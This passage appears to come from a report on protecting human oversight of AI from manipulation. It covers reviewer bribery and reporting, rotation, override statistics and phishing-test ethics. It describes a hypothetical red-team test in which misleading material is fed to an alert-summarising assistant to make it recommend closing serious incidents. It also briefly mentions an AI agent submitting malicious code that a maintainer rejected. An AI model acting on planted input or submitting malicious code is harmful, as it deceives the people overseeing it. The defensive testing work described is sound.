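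A reviewer who is offered a bribe or threatened needs to be able to report it to someone other than her manager, since the manager could be involved. She should also be able to hand over the case without losing pay or missing a target. Attackers might use the reporting system to make false accusations and get an honest reviewer taken off a case, so an allegation alone shouldn't lead to her suspension. The number of reports is hard to interpret, because zero could mean either that nobody has approached the staff or that the staff don't trust the system.

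Rotation limits how long an attacker can benefit from a relationship with one reviewer. The EDPS describes a proposal to use fixed terms or rotation to stop overseers from growing too close to the organisations they check. But rotation replaces experienced people with newcomers, who are easier to deceive, and it does little against an attacker who needs only one decision. Assigning cases at random, as suggested earlier for labellers, avoids some of this loss of experience.

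Better pay and stable contracts may raise the price of a bribe, and the EDPS considers decent working conditions the basis of effective oversight. Managers also have to let overseers reject a system's output. In Poland's public employment service, advisers were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. An attacker who corrupts the algorithm may not need to deceive the advisers there.

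### Testing people and AI together under attack

A company can test each safeguard separately and still not know whether an attack would succeed. *Rethinking Penetration Testing* proposes a test in six steps:

1. Define what the system must achieve.
2. Map how the AI affects it.
3. Identify what an attacker could influence.
4. Decide what counts as failure.
5. Run the attack scenarios.
6. Report the evidence.

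The paper's example is an AI assistant that summarises security alerts for human analysts. The objective is that nobody closes or downgrades a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. Testers first check that the assistant handles a known incident correctly. They then add misleading material that an outsider could realistically get it to read, and repeat the test several times because the model's output can vary. An attack succeeds only if it causes a defined failure, such as a recommendation to close a serious incident; a badly worded summary isn't enough.

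The example is hypothetical, and the paper lists testing joint human and AI decisions under attack as an open research problem. To include the analysts properly, testers would give them realistic cases at their normal workload and randomly assign some analysts to see the manipulated version. The testers could repeat the test on a busy day, or combine the false summary with a fake instruction from a manager. They would mainly measure how often the whole attack succeeded, because multiplying the AI's error rate by the analysts' can be badly misleading, as the invoice example showed.

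If the assistant gives a wrong summary but the analyst catches it, the objective is still met. Under the paper's definitions, this would count as behavioural susceptibility rather than a successful penetration. Testers should still record it as a near miss, since a more tired analyst might not catch the next wrong summary. They also need to run enough attempts to support their conclusion. If 30 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

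Three measures from ordinary work can show where to test next.

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught, by type | Reviewers catch crude errors but miss plausible ones | Some planted cases were genuinely ambiguous |
| Decision time compared with difficulty | Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | An expert recognises a familiar problem quickly |
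| Overrides by type of case | Reviewers almost never override one type | The AI is very accurate on that type |

An overall override rate can hide the cases an attacker would choose. Suppose the clerk overrides the AI on 48 of 200 large invoices and 2 of 800 small ones. Her overall rate is 5%, which sounds reasonable, but her rate for small invoices is only 0.25%. According to the EDPS, an external audit in Spain found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like the approval rates for AI agents, that figure alone can't show how carefully people checked.

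These records need protection too, because they would show an attacker which cases reviewers rarely question. Managers should also avoid using them to set personal targets, because a reviewer who knows that her manager tracks decision times can leave a case open while she does something else.

### Consent, deception and harm to staff

A realistic test usually involves some deception, because people behave differently when they know an attack is coming. Employees at UC San Diego Health knew the hospital ran phishing exercises but not when, and had been assured that the results would not affect their employment. Ho and colleagues worked with anonymised data. But the hospital offered no debriefing beyond the training pages, so people in the control group who clicked saw an error message with no explanation.

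The university's ethics board classified the project as research that did not involve human subjects, because the data already existed and were anonymous. That may be reasonable for the analysis, but it doesn't address which deceptions an employer should use. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some employees welcomed phishing exercises, and other studies that suggest the exercises make staff more stressed and less confident. Fake announcements about holidays or pay may test staff effectively, but they could also make staff distrust genuine messages.

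Before testing, a company should agree with staff representatives on which kinds of deception it may use, and it should debrief everyone afterwards. Permission from the system's owner to attack the software is not consent from the people who use it. Surprise tests of threats or bribes are hard to justify, because a fake threat still frightens people and a fake bribe tempts them to do something that could get them fired. Volunteers can instead talk through a scenario and practise reporting it. Testers should avoid exposing content reviewers to additional violent material just to measure their attention.

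### Do these safeguards blame the weakest party?

A company that trains, tests and monitors its overseers can easily end up blaming them. Ho and colleagues' institution told its employees to be a "Human Firewall", but such employees usually don't choose the software, the workload or the payment limits. A labeller paid per item has even less control. The EDPS compares blaming overseers to attributing plane crashes to "pilot error", which can hide poor training, bad design or pressure from management. If someone misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system gave her more alerts than she could handle.

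The phishing trial supports this objection. About 10% of employees had clicked a phishing link by the end of the first month, and 56% had done so by the end of the eighth. Punishing everyone who clicked would have meant punishing most of the staff.

Human review does stop attacks. In 2026, for example, a maintainer refused an AI agent's malicious code. Removing people from decisions because they sometimes fail would mean losing their ability to notice what the software missed. It might not help the staff either, since they may still have to deal with the consequences.

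The objection is stronger as an argument about accountability than as one against human review. A company can depend on the clerk's judgement without holding her responsible for conditions she doesn't control. She is responsible if she knowingly takes a bribe, but her manager is responsible for a queue that leaves her 20 seconds per invoice, and whoever sets the payment limits is responsible for how much one mistake can cost. If half the team misses the same planted invoice, the company should check the screen design and the workload first.
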